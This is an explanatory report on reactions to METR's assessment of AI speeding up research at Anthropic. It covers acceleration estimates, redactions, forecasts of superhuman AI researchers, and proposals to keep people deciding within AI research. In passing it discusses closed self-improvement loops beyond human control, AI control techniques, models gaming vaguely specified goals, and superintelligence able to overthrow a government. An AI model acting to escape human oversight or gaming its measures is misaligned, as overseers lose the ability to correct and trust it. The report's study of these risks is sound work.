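# Responses to METR's report on AI speeding up research at Anthropic: proposals for keeping humans in the loop

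## What METR found, and what it means for humans to be in the loop

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of designing, training and testing new AI models. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI now writes most of the code and runs many of the experiments. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is an outside attempt to measure how far Anthropic has moved toward RSI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the speedup. Researchers, commentators and policy analysts responded with proposals about what people should still decide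 as AI takes over more of the work.

### How METR worked inside Anthropic

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do and assesses the risks they pose. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. METR has no legal power to inspect companies, so it depends on them to grant access. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic have given it access and free tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure how much their models are used.

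Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the process outside METR's own pages. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR spent about 28 person-weeks on the work at Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own longer list, which adds metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning (the two main phases of training a model), Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts of a future model's metrics. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given METR employees company equipment and desks in its offices. There were six of these employees,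 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) noted that METR neither requested nor received hands-on access. The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

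METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed all of this, as well as the fact that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it did so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

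### A doubling with wide error bars

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. The team wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

The public part of the evidence is a benchmark index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model, and AECI is Anthropic's own version of it. Acceleration here means a ratio of two slopes:

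acceleration = (AECI points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (AECI points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025)

In its main analysis, METR estimated that the index is now climbing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, if the index had been climbing by 10 points a year, it would now climb by 19. At that rate, Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in the past year.

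The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explained, it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models go into the fit. It also leaves out the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. That assumption matters a great deal because an index of this kind has no natural unit, and whether the newest models appear to have leapt ahead or kept their old pace depends on how much the top of the scale is stretched or compressed. Under the alternatives that METR tried, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

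As a further check, METR included models from all developers in the analysis and got a lower number, 1.4. Bot Mutiny reported METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, in which case part of the later rise is only a return to its usual pace.

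Mowshowitz pointed out, however, that METR's figure rose to 1.9 with Anthropic's recent internal models in the data, up from an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in one of the company's system cards (the technical documents that accompany its models). He thinks that on public models alone, one could still describe the past year as a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The internal data make that description hard to defend. Anyone who judges the pace from product launches therefore has weaker evidence than Anthropic's staff.

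Benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach full marks on them. Two weeks after the assessment, METR published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

So the index alone makes a doubling plausible but does not establish it. The METR team chose "about twice" partly because of other evidence, which Anthropic did not let it publish. On the day the finding came out, the news agency AP (2026) reported it as development "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. That is a fair summary, but it omits that the finding applies only to well-specified tasks.

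### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

In the reasoning it could make public, METR argued by elimination. The obvious alternative to AI as the cause is training compute, the processing power used to make a model, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Another is hiring, which one Anthropic researcher named as probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Cotra (2026),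 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that Anthropic had redacted the reasons for the judgment about October 2026. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted text.

Interviews suggest how the effect might work. One researcher said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people try far more ideas with AI. Staff also answered informal Slack polls by clicking emoji, and their average estimate of their own speed-up from the best internal model was about 12 times. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic had run a more careful poll of 130 research employees in March, with a median answer of about 4 times as much output, and wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of their own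 speed-up. Their estimates also concern a person's output, and a faster researcher may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

Nearly all of this is AI helping people. METR found that, without human help, AI is not yet able to make major advances in the parts of training that matter most, although researchers reported "signs of life".

METR also looked for anything that would stop the pace from rising further. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, and Mowshowitz added that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns. Several commentators based forecasts on this finding, but it is among the hardest for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

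### What the redactions keep from readers

Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's table of what it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more capability Anthropic gets from the same compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outside readers can follow the argument from AECI to a figure between 1.1 and 2.9, but not how METR narrowed that to "about twice", how it arrived at 80%, or why it sees no obstacle ahead.

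Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees responsible scaling at the company, posted on X that he agreed with much of what METR had concluded, and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit. If the hidden pages explain how to double the pace of AI research, publishing them would spread the acceleration that worries people. But the company with the most to lose from a damaging finding also chose what to withhold. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing the choice, and noted that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future by being willing to criticise redactions.

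Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the case in the redacted evidence is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR was more guarded. It described much of the redacted evidence as having several plausible interpretations, and said researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure how to put it together.

### The acceleration threshold and the August risk report

The figure of two also appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules on which safeguards apply when its models reach set levels of capability. The version in force since July 2026 contains a marker for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra says has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research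 rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

In its S-1, the filing the US securities regulator requires before a company sells shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Her case for the second condition is strong, because the condition only requires "plausibly" and a guess of 80% is more than enough. Whether the first condition is met is less clear. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, while the RSP refers to overall capabilities. The baselines also differ. The RSP compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the earlier era, whereas METR used a nineteen-month window that may have been a slow one for Anthropic, and a faster baseline would give a smaller ratio. However, the words "or expect" let Anthropic declare the threshold met before it has the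 measurements. There is a separate dispute about whether this kind of marker can trigger anything useful.

METR had already had this argument with Anthropic over an earlier set of models. In the public version of its periodic risk report for August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded a factor of two. Using figures from that version, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

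METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the threshold may have been crossed months before Anthropic told investors that this was imminent.

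In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the corresponding section of the February risk report and reached a similarly mixed conclusion. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating it completely, which was METR's headline finding six months later.

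### Where people stand in the research cycle

We can't tell from a doubled pace how much people still decide, and writers use the terms for this loosely. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D. Anthropic plainly has that already. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described something much stricter in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). He wrote of "no-human-involved AI R&D", meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously, and put the chance of it by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in this strict sense, while other writers apply the term to any feedback from AI to better AI, even when people still do work in between.

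A human is in the loop when a step cannot go ahead until a person has decided on it. A closed loop is AI research in which AI proposes, carries out, evaluates and adopts changes with no human decision between the steps. People may still watch a closed loop through dashboards and logs, but the work goes ahead whether or not they look. The table applies these definitions to one schematic research cycle.

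| Step | A person decides | A person only watches | No person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | A researcher picks the problem and the measure of success | A researcher reads a list of questions that AI is already pursuing | AI picks its next question from its last result |
| Write the code | An engineer approves the design before work starts | An engineer follows along as an agent writes | Agents pass code to other agents |
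| Run the experiment | A person releases compute for each run | A person sees the runs on a screen and can stop them | AI starts and ends runs by itself |
| Judge the result | A researcher decides whether to believe it | A researcher reads AI's verdict afterwards | One model grades another model's work |
| Adopt the change | A person signs off before the change takes effect | A person gets a notice afterwards | The change takes effect once an automated reviewer passes it |

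Anthropic is at different points in different rows, according to its published figures, which are mostly from spring 2026. Writing code has moved furthest. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality.

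Running experiments towards a fixed goal is close behind. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

In a larger trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so they made the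 decision in the table's first row and left the middle of the cycle to AI.

Anthropic still sees a large gap between Claude and its researchers in choosing what to work on. It tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn. Claude was given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of the session, judged whether that step was better than the human's. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, where the human's move was strong, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

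A model did the judging in that test, which also shows how far AI has moved into the work in the fourth row. A Claude judge also produced Anthropic's figure of 76% success on the most open-ended coding tasks. In the last row, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the codebase before they are merged. Anthropic calculated that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People also review code, and their reviews have become the slow part of the process.

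Anthropic drew a timeline of overall automation with five stages: people write everything by hand, chatbots supply snippets, coding agents edit whole files, autonomous agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, and finally models build and train their successors, which it called "closing the loop". It placed itself at the fourth stage. Anthropic also keeps internal data on how far AI leads its research, and an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, which Mowshowitz reproduced, has Claude in the lead by mid-2027. Anthropic thought its most likely future was that AI would do most of the development while people kept setting directions and judging results. Under full RSI, it expected people to move mostly to oversight and verification.

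The pressure against keeping people in the cycle comes from simple arithmetic, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If human decisions take a tenth of the original working time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole cycle runs about 5.3 times faster, and human decisions take up more than half of the remaining time. However fast the AI becomes, the cycle can't run more than ten times faster than it originally did unless the human decisions take less time. Anthropic reported an early case of this, in which human code review had become a new bottleneck. A company can get more speed by making its reviewers faster, having them look at fewer changes, or removing them.

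## How commentators turned the speed-up into an estimate of the time left

Within a month of METR's assessment, commentators who had read the same few numbers disagreed by more than a decade about when AI could take over AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI capable of this to arrive in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. The earlier date makes a rule about which decisions people must make in AI research look urgent, while the later one may make it look premature.

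Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be an intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines the term as years of AI progress happening in months or less. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI R&D. Because a company can run many copies of an AI system at once, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better AI systems. Many writers expect this to end in superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best human experts at nearly everything.

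### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, published her extrapolation on 6 November, the day after the assessment came out. She claimed that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Most of her argument is about how much faster researchers must already be working for Anthropic's overall pace to have doubled.

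She treats a model's capability as the product of two things, the compute that goes into training it and a set of "compute multipliers". These are improvements in algorithms and architecture that get more out of the same compute. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, so the multipliers have to account for the whole doubling. On a logarithmic scale the two growth rates add up. If *m* is the old growth rate of the multipliers, *m*′ the new one, and *c* the unchanged growth rate of training compute, then

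*m*′ + *c* = 2(*m* + *c*), so *m*′ ÷ *m* = 2 + *c* ÷ *m*

The multipliers must therefore grow more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimated perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which is what the formula gives if compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as the multipliers did. She then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Her next step goes from multipliers to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra labour alone buys less than its full value. Cotra used a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, and gave labour and experiment compute equal weight:

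rate of finding multipliers ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so the help from AI must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guessed that, after several months of this, the gain in labour is now about 10 times. She compared it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than giving each of them nine colleagues.

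Cotra called the figure very uncertain and noted that it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But the model and the polls are both rough, so their agreement is weak evidence for either. Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting number. With starting numbers of 1.3 and 3, which METR said would not surprise it, the same two formulas give a labour gain ranging from about 2 to 25 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

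Some sceptics object to the starting number. METR measured the pace on well-specified tasks, and Cotra's first step treats that as the pace of capabilities overall. Lorica thought it unclear how well findings from tasks with clear answers apply to messier work. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and gained from appearing to accelerate. That is a fair reason for caution about the company's charts, but a weaker reason to doubt METR's conclusion, because METR controlled that conclusion and Anthropic's own public risk report in August had put the speed-up below a factor of two.

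A related objection is that AI research itself lacks clear answers. Cindy Wu argued on X that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model cannot game. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replied that the field already has plenty of objective measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on what improved pretraining between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures, but that the data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. On that evidence, AI that is good at machine learning could do much of the data work too. Patel's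 reply is a reason to think that AI can become good at AI research, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at anything that benchmarks miss.

### What compounding does to a year

To estimate a date from even a tenfold gain in labour, Cotra has to assume that the gain will keep growing as models improve, which she considers a reasonable default. The table illustrates this with invented doubling times. In each row, progress starts at twice the old pace, and the last two columns measure progress in years at the old pace.

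| What the pace does | Pace after one year | Progress in one year | Progress in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2 times | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Doubles every year | 4 times | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |
| Doubles every six months | 8 times | 4.3 years | 21.6 years |

For a doubling time of *d* years, progress after *T* years is 2*d*(2^(*T*/*d*) − 1) ÷ ln 2.

After one year, the first two rows differ by less than a year of progress. METR's uncertainty about today's pace is larger than that, so a single year of data may not show which row is right. After two years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than five. Even in the bottom row, superintelligence arrives within a year only if it was about four years away at the old pace. If it was further away, each doubling would have to come sooner than the one before for it to arrive in that time.

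### Davidson's feedback loop

Whether the pace keeps doubling is the subject of Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, asked whether AI that improves AI can make progress accelerate when the stock of compute stays fixed. He broke the process into a loop, with ECI standing for how good the models are:

higher ECI → more AI research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

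From METR's findings, he thought it pretty clear that AI will fully automate AI R&D sooner than he had expected, because AI already speeds up research more than he had expected and is also improving faster. He raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately. In an intelligence explosion, progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over all the research, until it reaches superintelligence. Full automation could happen without one. AI might do all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027 and then improve at a fast but steady rate, because each further gain was harder to find.

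#### Better models, more labour

Davidson changed his mind most about how much research labour a given rise in ECI produces. According to METR, quality-adjusted labour grew quickly while ECI rose only about as much as it would have in two years at the old pace. He had expected a rise of that size to produce much less labour.

Critics of this step doubt that AI is supplying as much research labour as the numbers suggest. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued this in September, before METR's assessment. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economics writer Smith (2026), later summarised his argument that OpenAI's data showed AI could automate only short chunks of the research process. Anthropic's figures from about the same time suggest that AI could do more. GovAI cited the company's report that in August AI completed 26% of Anthropic's internal R&D work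 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting in September on an Anthropic chart of automation levels, denied that such numbers imply faster progress. He argued that handing over tasks is different from automating a whole process, and cited software engineering as the precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI to take over any work that someone can specify as a task, while people keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. METR's later finding is evidence that delegation at Anthropic has brought some extra speed. But Narayanan also argued that a rise in productivity is visible at once, whereas real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, and a benchmark index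 cannot measure that progress.

#### More labour, more research effort

Davidson learned less about the next link, which is how much extra labour adds to total research effort. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for compute, a tenfold increase in labour adds little. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which a doubling does not test. The doubling also does not test whether some important algorithms emerge only in larger training runs, in which case a company with a fixed stock of compute would not find them. METR did not find a serious bottleneck over the next year, but this changed Davidson's view only slightly because METR was not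 confident and Anthropic had redacted the analysis.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration, whereas METR had ruled out only training compute. This objection also applies to Cotra's argument, because her squaring assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. By her formula, if Anthropic now has twice the experiment compute that she assumed, the required gain in labour halves.

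#### More effort, higher ECI

The last link depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model, a loop with a strength of 1 sustains itself because each gain produces another of the same size. Naam's estimate then implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. A first gain of 10 points would lead to 1 or 2 more, then to a fraction of a point, and the total would never pass about 12.5. Progress would continue only as long as people kept adding compute and money, and Naam argued that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more of both.

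Smith also described work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Naam's weakest argument now is that there was no sign of acceleration, because METR's later data on unreleased models contradict it, at least for Anthropic. His estimate of the feedback loop's strength holds up better, since a pace can double and then stop rising. Naam conceded that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

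Davidson moved a little the other way on this link. METR thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and he took this as a sign that progress had become somewhat easier to make. He also argued that sceptics who accept that progress has become faster, but doubt that AI labour is the reason, have to conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected, which also makes an explosion more likely. That conclusion can be avoided if hiring or experiment compute also grew faster, as Tadepalli suggested. Overall, Davidson thought the question "could still go either way".

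Erdil doubts that the loop would run for long. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published on 27 November, he described a software-only singularity, in which AI finds ever more efficient ways to use a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data, and the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops. He thought the evidence too weak to give this more than a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. He gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, put it above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

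### The AI Futures Project moves its forecast

Kokotajlo's group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had shortened only slightly. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change and named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason for it.

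Kokotajlo and his colleagues use the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as their main milestone. A company reaches it roughly when it would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, previously gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Every member now expects it in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

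Commentators calculated from METR's figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, a speed-up reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
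| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its R&D AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the rows is weaker support than it looks, because every row depends on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data, or both. Some of the simple methods may overestimate the time left because they leave out any further speed-up from automation, while the staff reports may underestimate it.

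The last row needs the most caution. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. The team kept only the runs that matched the assessment and based the new forecast on those. This is a reasonable way to update a forecast if the model has the right structure but the wrong settings. If the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons. The team looked into why the model had missed but came to no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main result.

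Tadepalli's main objection is to the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more milestone in AI research, so it takes evidence that research is speeding up as a reason to expect both sooner. People with longer timelines often disagree, arguing that superhuman skill at AI research would not supply the data AI needs to master other fields, because someone has to collect that data in the outside world. Tadepalli found this argument plausible but did not commit to it. He is right that METR's assessment offers no evidence either way, since METR studied only the automation of AI research.

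In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo answered that today's models need so much data because they learn inefficiently, and that automated researchers would soon fix this. Patel took a similar view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Both views depend on AI being able to solve the learning problem inside a data centre.

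### A more cautious forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of these updates but thought that some people had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He objected to treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline because past measurements are noisy and small changes in an exponential can move the date a lot. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, was more alarmed. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

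Mowshowitz was also puzzled that the assessment had changed anyone's views so much, since staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster pace for months. Yet he had noted in his earlier post that Ryan Greenblatt, a respected AI safety researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz set two conditions for anyone drawing up rules for AI research: their plan should not need more time than 2027 allows, and it should have a fallback in case the decisive events come later.

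## Essays arguing that people should keep deciding within AI research

A company can require a person's approval for certain steps in its AI research without waiting for a law or a scientific breakthrough, so this kind of plan fits into the short time that Mowshowitz allows. Several writers argued for such plans in the autumn of 2026, some before METR's assessment and some after, but they disagree about why people are needed. Some think that AI research goes wrong without human judgement. Others would want people involved even if AI did the research well, because people who no longer make the decisions cannot change the research's direction.

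### Why a closed loop might go nowhere

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, takes the first view. Eryk Salvaggio is an artist and researcher who writes about AI, and the website Tech Policy Press published his essay on 17 November. He asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He argues that, in practice, a company replaces human judgement piece by piece and needs an automated signal to replace each piece, such as a test that a program can grade. How well the system improves depends on the quality of those signals. Something has to produce and change them, and he thinks today's models cannot do this equally well for every layer of their own design.

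Salvaggio credits much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. He accepts that the gains are real, but they come on tasks with checkable answers, and he sees no reason to assume that the other abilities needed for self-improvement are growing too.

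He says a system that nobody can redirect is like a microphone picking up its own speaker, with the sound looping until only noise is left. AI agents are usually many copies of one model with the same training, so they converge on the same tasks. Narayanan had raised a similar worry in September, that if everyone uses the same few models, each researcher can become more productive while ideas across the field grow more alike. He thought it was too early to tell whether this would hurt AI companies.

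The microphone comparison is weaker than it looks, because every training run brings new information into the AI research loop, and a bad idea can get a bad score even if all the agents liked it. Salvaggio has better evidence in an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. Agents designed and ran their own studies of the same questions, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not respond to feedback and kept going when an approach had plainly failed. Their failure to use this outside information supports Salvaggio's argument, although the experiment covered only two research questions and models have improved since.

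On the same day as Salvaggio, invertedpassion argued that a crude form of self-improvement is already happening and will scale up, citing the industry that sells training tasks to AI companies. A supplier hires an expert in a field such as cross-border buyouts to design a simulated office, a task and a rubric for success, and AI agents increasingly speed up each part of this work. Salvaggio could accept this account, since a human expert still writes the rubric. The two disagree about how far AI can advance by relying on judgement supplied by human experts.

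If Salvaggio is right, people should choose what the agents try to improve and decide when to abandon a line of work. But he concedes that a company could build better systems by automating variety well. If AI becomes able to tell that an approach has failed and find a different one, his argument will no longer support leaving that decision to people.

Salvaggio also describes METR's assessment as "commissioned by Anthropic", which suggests that Anthropic ordered and paid for it. This is misleading because METR took no payment beyond free tokens, as Bot Mutiny reported. Salvaggio's point about the redactions is stronger.

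### Enough points of oversight, but not one on every task

Narayanan argues that people should stay involved in research even if AI becomes good at it. His group had found that agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended work, but he set this aside because AI might soon overcome these limits. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, and he calls the resulting human bottleneck good and essential for staying in control.

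He asks for enough points of oversight across the whole process, rather than a person in the loop on every task. He also asks for investment in human understanding and in AI control, meaning techniques that limit the harm an AI system can do even if its aims are bad. With those in place, he thinks more capable AI need not be bad for safety. The balance can break with "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), when AI improves itself without people in the loop.

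He proposes regulating that closed loop, which he considers arguably a more important and more workable target than the amount of computing power a company uses, the arrival of superintelligence or the level of harm a model could do. His short note does not explain why, but one could argue that a limit on computing power restricts only an input, and the same input produces a stronger model as algorithms improve. An inspector could check whether a person approved a change before it took effect by asking the company for that person's name and the record of the approval.

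An inspector would also need to know which changes the rule covers. A company could satisfy a loosely written rule by having someone click "approve" once a day. Lorica, responding to METR on 6 November, raised the same problem for regulators, asking what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) have since proposed a fuller oversight design in *How to govern self-improving AI*.

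Narayanan welcomed OpenAI's statement that companies should not pursue fully autonomous RSI "unless and until it can be done safely". In the same statement, OpenAI warned that people could lose practical control over research processes they no longer understand.

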